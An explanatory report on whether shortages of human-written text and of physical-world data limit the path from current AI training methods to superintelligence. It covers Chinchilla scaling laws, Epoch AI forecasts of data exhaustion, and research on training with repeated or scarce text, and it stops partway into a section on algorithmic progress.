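# Do limits on data and on knowledge of the physical world bound the route from current AI methods to superintelligence?

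## The claim and what is needed to judge it

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from recorded data, most of it text written by people. Some researchers argue that current methods cannot lead to superintelligence because human writing is running out as a source of training data and contains too little information about how the physical world works. Others expect more computing power, data that the systems generate themselves, learning by trial and error, and new sensors to make up for the shortage, or expect it only to delay progress.

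Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain, including science and practical planning. AlphaGo, which beats every human at Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each masters only a single field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a higher standard. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The choice of standard matters because a shortage of data could prevent AI from meeting the higher one but not the lower one.

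### How a current system is made

Developers start with pre-training, in which they train a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, on a huge body of recorded data, mostly text. The text is split into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. The aim of pre-training is to lower the loss, which is the average prediction error on text held back from training.

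Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. The check can be a set of tests for a computer program or a proof checker for mathematics, so nobody has to write out the right answer in advance. These later stages used to be small compared with pre-training, but Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year these stages have started to match and overtake it in compute use. According to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 also found that improvements increasingly come from work done after pre-training.

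The trained model can also use compute while it is being used. Reasoning models generate and compare several outcomes before choosing an answer, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, and many systems can look up documents or run code. The parameters stay fixed throughout, and what the model encounters in use changes them only if the developers collect the records and train it again.

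"Current methods" means these three stages together. The term's boundary is unclear, and the answer depends a good deal on where it is drawn. Genewein and colleagues describe a fairly broad consensus that the current recipe will not reach even the general ability of a median human. They treat the missing pieces, such as continual learning (a model that keeps learning while people use it), as extensions of the present approach, and reserve the term "paradigm shift" for entirely new architectures or training procedures. It is easy to argue that current methods will fall short if the recipe stays fixed, but much harder if the term covers everything the laboratories may add to it.

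### The scaling law, and what a fixed stock of data does to it

The most exact statement of how data limits a model comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

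N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The remaining letters are constants estimated by the fit. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the added loss from using a model of finite size, and B/D^b is the added loss from training it on a finite sample of text.

If the amount of data D is fixed and the model size N grows, A/N^a shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E + B/D^b. A larger model cannot bring the loss below that value, because neither E nor B/D^b depends on N.

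Training compute C, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is about 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token. For a given C, a bigger model must therefore be trained on fewer tokens. The formula's loss is lowest where a·A/N^a equals b·B/D^b, which in practice means roughly 20 tokens per parameter, or D = 20N. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio hardly changes as compute grows, because the two exponents are nearly equal. Model size and data should therefore each grow at about the square root of compute.

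Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute as for Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times the parameters and about a quarter of the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

The constants in the original paper were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024). Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. These put Chinchilla's loss at about 1.974, which corresponds to giving the true next token a probability of roughly one in seven. The table applies these constants to larger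 compute budgets. In one column, all the extra compute goes into a bigger model with no new text, and in the other it is split equally between model and data.

| Compute, as a multiple of Chinchilla's | Loss with data fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens | Loss with model and data growing together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 1.929 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 1.909 | 1.886 |
| 10,000 | 1.896 | 1.848 |
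| No limit | 1.892 | 1.817 |

At ten times the compute, the lack of new text makes almost no difference. At a hundred times, balanced training reaches a loss below 1.892, which a model limited to the existing text cannot reach at any size. So on this measure, a fixed stock of text seems to slow progress slightly at first and cap it only later.

These numbers are uncertain. From the third row on, the fixed-data column describes models with 0.2 tokens per parameter or fewer, where the formula is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because the formula matched them badly. Some of these runs had losses up to 70 percent higher than models trained with similar compute, for reasons the team could not establish. If larger models behave the same way, the column understates their loss. The original runs also used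 each piece of text at most once, so the fit does not show what happens when developers repeat it. The fit also covers only pre-training, and a lower limit on prediction error does not by itself establish a limit on what a system can do after reinforcement learning.

The formula shows why data became a worry. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 216 trillion tokens for balanced training, not far below the 300 trillion or so that Epoch AI estimates for all usable public human text. Such a run would take about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly a hundred times the 10^26 that the largest runs probably passed in 2025. Developers also often want more than 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises training loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that companies deliberately train small models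 far past it because they are cheaper to run.

### Three kinds of shortage

"Running out of data" can mean several things, and D in the formula captures one of them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) uses a division that it credits to the researcher Herbie Bradley:

- **Quantity.** There is too little data of a kind the developers already have, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding exercises at the same level of difficulty.
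- **Quality.** The data covers the right skill at too low a level. Worked solutions by experts to hard mathematical problems would help here, and so would throwing out bad examples.
- **Coverage.** No data shows the skill at all. Forethought's examples include operating machines in a factory, and the steps of building a financial model where the existing data holds only finished models.

A quality problem would change the constants in the scaling law, since the fit holds for one particular mix of text. The law would not show a coverage problem, because developers measure loss on held-out text from the same sources as the training text. A skill missing from the training text is then missing from the test as well, and a model can approach the ideal loss without any exposure to it. Coverage is the important problem for the argument about the physical world, and the mathematics helps least with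 it.

### The argument in four premises

Writers who expect a barrier put the case in different ways. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. What current methods can do is bounded by the information they are trained on.
2. That information is finite and poor in physical structure.
3. Compute, synthetic data, trial and error and new sensors cannot make up the difference.
4. Superintelligence needs what is missing.

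Whether the first premise is true depends largely on what counts as information. AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself, without studying human games. If only human records count as information, AlphaZero is a counterexample, at least for chess. The premise is true but nearly trivial if the rules of chess and the results of those games count too. In support of the premise, Genewein and colleagues offer a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as many tokens as today's models, all from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model would reason its way to general relativity, since it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism to build on. That seems right, but it rests on intuition, since there is too little pre-Newtonian writing to fill a modern training set. Physicists themselves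 also needed new observations, in addition to old books.

Hardly anyone disputes the first half of the second premise, that human text is finite at any given date. The contested half is that this text contains little physical structure. The best-known argument for it is Yann LeCun's comparison of the bytes a young child sees with the bytes in a training corpus. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the wider complaint that for most tasks the written record holds descriptions and advice but no trace of anyone doing the task. He likens training on it to training AlphaZero on chess commentary. He makes an exception for code, because there the text is the work. According to heise online, the International AI Safety Report found that models still fail at counting objects and at reasoning about physical space. This finding fits the premise but doesn't establish it, because such a weakness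 could come from the data, the architecture or the training, and a later model may not share it.

The third premise is the hardest to establish, because it requires every substitute for human data to fail. One proposed substitute is to let a model spend extra compute improving its own answers, keep the better ones, and train the next model on them. Genewein and colleagues think this could supply good data just beyond a model's present level, though they also cite evidence that naive repeated training on a model's own output leads to a plateau or degeneration. Reed objects to simulation because a system confined to a data centre cannot tell whether practice on simulated tasks has improved its skill at the real ones, and because some important data, such as what buyers turn out to prefer, does not exist until somebody acts in the market.

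The definition of superintelligence includes science and practical planning, so a superintelligence must have some grasp of the physical world. How much of that grasp must come from outside existing records is an open question. Running many copies of a system may be one way around any such need. Genewein and colleagues suggest that millions of fast, well-coordinated copies of a roughly human-level system might together surpass any human organisation, even if no single copy does. Ability is also distinct from knowledge of particular facts. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that even a very capable AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Such a wait would limit what the system could know by a given date, but it could still be a superintelligence.

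### How strong a conclusion, and who draws it

If all four premises hold in full, the shortage **stops** current methods before they reach superintelligence. If the substitutes work but take years or cost a great deal, it **slows** progress. If the substitutes fail within current methods, but a different kind of system could gather the missing data or do without it, the shortage **redirects** research towards that kind of system. Evidence for one outcome may not be evidence for another. For example, a sharp rise in what laboratories pay experts for training examples would support the claim that the shortage slows progress, but would not help show whether it stops current methods.

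LeCun, a Turing Award winner who now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, is the best-known proponent of the view that there is a barrier. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that in April 2026 he called language models "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and urged a turn to world models, systems that predict how the world will change in response to an action. He argues that language models cannot get past the barrier and that the field should change direction, and his company has raised over $1 billion on the basis of that argument. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also doubts that networks trained by prediction build reliable models of the world, and wants to combine them with explicit symbolic reasoning.

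Most people at the frontier laboratories, who have a commercial stake of their own, doubt that these limits are a barrier. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, writes of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind think that data may well hinder progress without fundamentally blocking it, but they leave the question open. Forethought expects shortages to slow an explosion in AI research without stopping it.

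Reed and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel belong to a third group. They accept that superintelligence is possible, but Reed expects it only through deployment across the economy, where systems would meet real problems and consequences. Others emphasize experiments, because new ideas about nature have to be tested, and a test can go only as fast as the physical process it studies. This group disagrees with the optimists mostly about timing. According to Transformer, the optimists expect superintelligence to take months once AI can do its own research, while the sceptics expect it to take perhaps five years, twenty or longer.

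## How much human text exists and when training will use it up

Human text is "used up" when one training run takes in all of it, leaving no new text for a larger run. How soon a shortage could matter depends on how much text there is and how fast developers' use of it grows. Most people in the dispute take both numbers from Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) first forecast that developers would be using all high-quality text by 2024. A revised version of the paper (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) raised its estimate of the stock to about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to around 2028.

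### From web pages to 300 trillion tokens

The revised estimate starts with the number of pages in Google's index. Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words whose frequency in web text they knew, looked up how many results Google reports for each, and used these counts to estimate the size of the index. Their median estimate was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, hold about 7,000 bytes of plain text on average, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Combining these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. Their own median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

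Much of this text is not worth training on. In one experiment the researchers cite, a model did best when its developers kept only a tenth of the raw web text, but other filters keep far more, so the researchers used a range of 10 to 40 percent. Finally, they adjusted for repetition, because a model learns something from reading the same text again. Earlier experiments suggested that repetition could multiply a dataset's effective size by at most 3 to 15. The researchers capped the factor at 5 because anything higher would need a very inefficient training run.

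For example, keeping a fifth of 510 trillion tokens and tripling the result gives 306 trillion, close to the published figure. Only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct text; the rest are repeats. People who quote the 300 trillion figure often don't mention that it includes repeated text.

The published 90 percent interval for the stock of human text runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Training datasets grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2010 and 2024, and at that rate a stock ten times as large would last only 2.6 years longer. The web also grows too slowly to add much time. Villalobos and colleagues estimate its growth at 0 to 10 percent a year, and they found that Google's index had stayed about the same size for a decade, perhaps because pages disappear about as fast as new ones appear.

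The first forecast failed because it underestimated how much text was usable. It counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half of it from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then showed that filtered web text can train better models than curated collections do, which multiplied the estimate by five. Allowing for repeated training on the same text multiplied it again by two to five. By 2024, Databricks had trained DBRX on 12 trillion tokens and Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, both above the old limit. The amount of usable text depends partly on filtering and training techniques, so the figure of 300 trillion could be wrong for the same reason.

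### When training catches up

Villalobos and colleagues estimated when a single training run will use the whole stock of text by averaging two projections of dataset size. One continues the historical growth from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from the compute they expect developers to have and assumes the balanced ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Their median estimate is 2028, with an 80 percent interval of 2026 to 2032.

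A rough version of the calculation needs only the two rules from the previous section, C = 6ND and D = 20N. With D at 300 trillion tokens:

N = 300 trillion / 20 = 15 trillion parameters

C = 6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP

Epoch's own figure is higher, about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, because it estimates that the stock will be roughly 400 trillion tokens when training uses it up, and compute rises with the square of the data.

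The largest training run with a known estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The run in the example is 54 times larger. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives fourfold to fivefold growth a year since 2010. At those rates, training runs would reach the size of the example 2.5 to 2.9 years after Grok 4's release, in the first half of 2028.

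The text will run out sooner if developers overtrain, which means using more tokens per parameter than the balanced ratio to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Despite the name, overtraining does not damage the model. If a developer multiplies the ratio by k and keeps the compute fixed, the data grow by the square root of k and the model shrinks by the same factor. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the balanced ratio, and the 8-billion-parameter version had close to 100 times the balanced ratio. The table shows when 300 trillion tokens would run out at different ratios.

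| Overtraining | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Compute that uses 300 trillion tokens (FLOP) | Time after Grok 4, if compute grows 4 to 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2.5 to 2.9 years |
| 5 times | 100 | 3 trillion | 5.4 × 10^27 | 1.5 to 1.7 years |
| 10 times | 200 | 1.5 trillion | 2.7 × 10^27 | 1.0 to 1.2 years |
| 100 times | 2,000 | 150 billion | 2.7 × 10^26 | Already passed |

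Villalobos and colleagues reach similar dates with their fuller model: 2027 for fivefold overtraining and 2025 for hundredfold. They consider fivefold a reasonable guess for large models, since overtraining costs more the larger the run. There is no sign that anyone has trained a frontier model at the hundredfold ratio. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the datasets of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens, and a balanced run of Grok 4's size would need about 41 trillion. According to the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing dataset sizes for several of their largest models, so the true maximum could be higher.

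The example simplifies frontier training in several ways, some of which make the date too early and others too late. It assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many current models use only part of the network for each token, so the same compute can process more tokens, and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues found for dense models may not apply. This would probably bring the date forward. Reinforcement learning pushes the date back, because it uses compute that would otherwise go to training on web text. If it takes half of the total compute, the gap doubles from 54 to 108 and closes about half a year later.

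The assumption about growth is also hard to check. On trend, the largest training run should have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, but Grok 4 was still the largest that Epoch AI listed. Either companies have not disclosed larger runs or the growth of single runs has slowed. Slower growth would delay the exhaustion of text, but it would also weaken the case for rapid progress from larger runs.

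*AI in 2030* projects that if compute stays on trend, the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. Balanced training at that scale would need about 1,300 trillion tokens. That is more than the upper end of Epoch's interval for the stock, so uncertainty about the stock would stop mattering before the end of the decade. Epoch AI accepts that human text may run short by then and expects synthetic data, images and video to fill the gap.

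Developers could also keep enlarging their models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as using up to 100 times more compute in balanced training, but would take 100 to 1,000 times more actual compute. They think progress could continue this way, at a falling rate, for another three to six years before it plateaus. The corrected constants from the previous section suggest that the plateau would be close to the ideal loss of 1.817. A balanced run on 300 trillion tokens would reach a loss of about 1.840, and a model of unlimited size trained on the same text would reach 1.828. These figures extend the formula to 600 times more data than any of the runs behind it used, and nobody knows how much a difference of 0.01 in loss would affect ability at that level.

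### Closed websites, licences and private messages

The estimate counts all public text, whether or not its owners allow developers to use it, and many owners have started to refuse. In December 2024, Nature reported on an audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that examines AI datasets. The audit found that websites had blocked crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) from under 3 percent of the tokens in the best and most heavily used web sources in 2023, and from between 20 and 33 percent in 2024. The New York Times also sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital did the same in April 2024.

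Losing a third of all usable text would bring forward the date when training uses it up by only about half a year at the historical rate of growth. The damage to quality could be worse, since the restrictions fall on the best sources. It is hard to tell how far they have spread since 2024. Stefaan Verhulst, writing for Data Stewards (2026), complains that Stanford's index tracks compute and investment closely but does not systematically measure how access to data is closing.

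Some of the closed text is for sale. Amazon agreed in May 2025 to pay to use New York Times content in training, and according to Stanford HAI, Meta was reportedly holding similar talks with news organisations by the middle of that year. Developers gain quality and legal safety from such deals more than volume. Commissioning new text in bulk would be very expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

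Private text is the largest reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold about 1,000 trillion tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as much again. Adding both would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers could use most of this text, because the people who wrote it did not expect it to become training data, much of it is poor, and it is split among rival companies.

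AI writes a growing share of new public text. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that AI has written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. Pew Research Center cites another study, based on the Internet Archive, that puts the figure at 35 percent. Both figures are inexact because they rely on software to estimate whether a person wrote a text. If they are roughly right, the web can grow while the supply of new human writing stays flat or shrinks, and developers have to work harder to separate human text from AI text.

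### "Peak data" and what happened next

In 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the world had reached "peak data". Soon afterwards Elon Musk claimed that AI training had exhausted all human data. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes both remarks. Taken literally, Musk's claim was wrong on Epoch's numbers, because the largest known datasets held tens of trillions of tokens out of perhaps 100 trillion of usable public text, not counting repeated use. Sutskever's remark is easier to defend as a forecast that developers could no longer count on the supply of new text growing as it had. Two years later that looks broadly right. The Stanford report describes a shift from collecting more text to cleaning and selecting it, though its example is weaker than it suggests. It calls the small model Olmo 3.1 comparable to Grok 4 on a mathematics exam, but its chart gives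 78.1 percent for Olmo 3 and 92.7 percent for Grok 4.

AI progress did not slow by 2026, contrary to what "peak data" might suggest. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored about 137 in September 2024. Two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166.

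Developers changed their methods during the same period, so this acceleration does not show that text was plentiful. It roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds that reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models gain 6. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow an unusually clean comparison, because both were made from the same pre-trained model. V3 scored 133 in December 2024. R1, made mainly by reinforcement learning and released less than four weeks later, scored almost 140. Without another round of pre-training, DeepSeek gained about as much as non-reasoning models gain in a year.

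The slower series does not show text running short either. Almost all of its rise came in its last year, from 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It ends there because the leading laboratories turned to reasoning models, so it cannot show what pre-training on more text would have achieved afterwards. The switch does not prove that a shortage of text forced it, because reinforcement learning may have been the cheaper way to improve a model in 2024, and developers might have chosen it even with unlimited text.

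The index is also a poor measure of some data shortages. It draws largely on examinations in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science, and a program can check the answers in much of mathematics and coding. If models lacked data on how to repair a pump or run a laboratory, the score could keep rising at the same pace. The median date in Epoch's forecast is 2028, so even a perfect measure of progress up to September 2026 would not yet have tested that forecast.

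## How much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text

Once a training run takes in all the available text, a developer with more compute can still train on the same text again or train a larger model on it. Both methods help at first but eventually cause overfitting, in which the model memorises details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. How much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text depends on how far developers can take these methods before overfitting cancels the gain.

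### Repeating the same text

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for the value of repeated passes, also called epochs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain how it works. It replaces the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective number:

D_eff = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

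U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated from training runs. The first repeats are worth almost as much as new text, but the value of each further repeat declines. If R* is 15, for example, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. By then, another pass adds only 37 percent as much as the same amount of new text would, and the total can never exceed 16 times the original. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes worked nearly as well as new text, which became a common rule of thumb.

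In this formula, repeating text can stop helping but can never do harm. However, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff and colleagues excluded most of the runs that overfitted from their fit. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass.

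### Training with unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when text is scarce and compute is unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on that much text would have 10 million parameters. Their largest model was 140 times that size.

Standard training overfitted. Even when the researchers chose the best number of passes for each model, the one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, an old technique that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that only those the data keep reinforcing stay large. Developers usually set it to 0.1. The best setting was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two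 largest. Larger models then always did better, and the losses followed a smooth curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

This gives a floor of 3.43. By this formula, the largest model was already within 0.04 of the floor, so a bigger one would have gained little.

The researchers lowered the floor further by ensembling, which means training several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Each model seems to pick up different patterns, so the average is better than any single model's predictions. Three models of 300 million parameters were enough to beat the 3.43 floor. The best ensembles used more passes over the text and weaker weight decay than the best single model, which made each member overfit more.

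| Recipe, always on the same 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 |

Kim and colleagues estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17. They got this figure by extrapolating to an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble they trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, and standard training would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

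Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every member has to process every token. Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, avoids most of that compute. The researchers had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of this text and the original. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of the same size.

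Kim and colleagues also tested their methods by further training an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics text. An ensemble of eight models that used 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while one model that used all 73 billion available tokens averaged 39.2 percent. They call this a 17.5-fold reduction in data, but the comparison probably overstates the reduction because they had improved the settings for the small dataset and kept the original settings for the run on 73 billion tokens.

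Each floor in the table applies to one training recipe, and another recipe may do better. The text is the same in every row, yet the floor falls from 3.75 to 3.17. The researchers estimated most of the floors by fitting a curve to a few models and extrapolating it to infinity. The limit that the Chinchilla formula implies for a fixed stock of text is also specific to a training recipe. A real limit would have to hold for every possible way of learning from the text, and a curve that levels off cannot establish that.

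### Scaling laws for scarce data

Several groups published new scaling laws for repeated text in 2026. Lovelace and colleagues add an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes over the text, N is the size of the model, and U is the amount of distinct text.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the new law against two others by training the model each recommended for 500 million tokens and the same compute. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, recommended 700 million parameters and ten passes, which gave a loss of 3.02. Muennighoff's formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes, which gave 2.96. The new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which gave 2.88. They also found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut the penalty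 P by about 70 percent, so the penalty also depends heavily on the training recipe.

In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) model overfitting as depending on model size and the amount of distinct data, but not on the number of passes over that data. Their law implies that every fixed dataset has a best model size, beyond which results get worse even with unlimited compute. Kim and colleagues found instead that results kept improving as models grew, once they had tuned weight decay. Bryant and Liu stress that their fitted constants hold for only one training recipe, so a difference in recipes may explain the conflict.

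*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a shortage of text hurts larger models more. Its scaling law, SoftQ, includes this effect, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts that a shortage adds the same loss at every model size. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) keeps Muennighoff's approach but lets the value of a repeated token vary with model size and the amount of text.

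In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) noticed that the law of Lovelace and colleagues can predict that more compute will raise the loss. They attributed this to keeping the training settings fixed. When they increased weight decay with model size and number of passes, and added ensembles, the loss on 100 million tokens kept falling, to below 3.20 at the largest compute budget they tried. The earlier recipe's best loss was 3.35, reached with a tenth of that compute.

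| Law | Language models tested | When to stop repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Lovelace and colleagues | 15 million to 1 billion parameters | After a few passes; with more compute, train a larger model for fewer passes |
| Bryant and Liu | A small set of their own and five published sets of runs | No limit on passes, but a limit on model size |
| Xu and colleagues | 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters | No general rule; tune the number for each model |
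| Qin and colleagues | 14 million to 600 million parameters | After about four passes for a 3-billion-parameter model, sooner for larger ones |
| Chai and Xiong | 14 million to 2 billion parameters | After about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, later with more tokens per parameter |
| Baron and colleagues | 30 million to 398 million parameters | When passes stop paying, add models to the ensemble |

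Some of these disagreements arise because studies make different comparisons. Chai and Xiong show that a larger model overfits sooner than a smaller one trained on the same text. On one billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion did best after about four. When the amount of text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes over web text stayed at about four for every model size. Repetition also starts to hurt sooner with code than with prose.

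Qin and colleagues find that repeated text loses value as models grow, even at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, while Chai and Xiong find almost no effect of size. This unresolved disagreement matters for frontier models. The run from the previous section that would use up the stock of human text would have 15 trillion parameters and make three passes over 100 trillion distinct tokens. Those passes would be worth about 110 trillion new tokens under Qin's law, but more than 200 trillion under Chai and Xiong's.

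Chai and Xiong's method is more direct because they estimate the value of a repeat from measured losses, while Qin and colleagues infer it from a fitted formula, which can magnify small errors. But Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, and both calculations extrapolate the laws to models at least 25,000 times larger than those used to fit them. If repetition were worth nothing at that scale and datasets kept growing at their historical rate, training would use up the text only about 15 months earlier.

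### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens that the training program has hidden at random, whereas a standard language model learns to predict the next token. Each pass over the text hides different tokens, so the same text gives the model a new prediction problem every time.

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that this makes diffusion models better at learning from scarce text. Ni, Liu and colleagues report the same in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025). They trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, and it overtook a standard model with matched settings. Adding random noise to the standard model's training improved its results, but not enough to match the diffusion model.

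Two replies attribute most of the advantage to weak settings for the standard models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) concludes that it comes mainly from hiding tokens, and that standard models can match it with similar random disruption and weight decay. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens. Using strong weight decay instead of the usual amount lowered the diffusion model's loss from 3.60 to 3.48 and the standard model's from 3.88 to 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds on the true loss, so the two models are roughly level under strong weight decay.

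Hiding tokens still helps somewhat. When Xu and colleagues added it to the training of standard models that already had strong weight decay, it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the original comparison suggested. Nobody in this exchange reran Ni's largest experiment with strong weight decay, so diffusion could still have an advantage on larger datasets. However, in single-pass training, diffusion models may need up to 16 times as much compute as standard models.

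### From millions of tokens to trillions

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fivefold saving held throughout. They predict that it will persist with more text, because the loss falls at nearly the same rate under every recipe and seems to approach nearly the same final value. But 100 trillion tokens is more than 60,000 times their largest dataset. With that much text, their fitted curves predict a difference in loss of only about 0.03 between standard training and the combined recipe. Their estimates of the final loss vary by more than twice that amount across recipes, from 1.89 to 1.96, so the experiments cannot show whether the saving would persist at that scale.

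Even if it did survive, a fivefold saving would postpone the exhaustion of text by less than two years at the historical growth rate of datasets. It would also take an enormous amount of compute. Baron and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when an ensemble of two models becomes a better use of compute than a single model:

C = 14,000 × U^1.9

For 100 trillion tokens, this comes to 5.6 × 10^30 FLOP, about 11,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, training runs will reach that size in 2031 or 2032, several years after the median date for using up the text. The rule comes from datasets of at most 400 million tokens, so the date is very rough. Stronger weight decay and moderate repetition could help before then. Compute can partly replace new text, which is evidence against a hard stop, but the compute needed rises steeply enough to make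 a slowdown plausible.

### Better data and "algorithmic progress"

Researchers often measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Better training text also reduces the compute needed, so some of the measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

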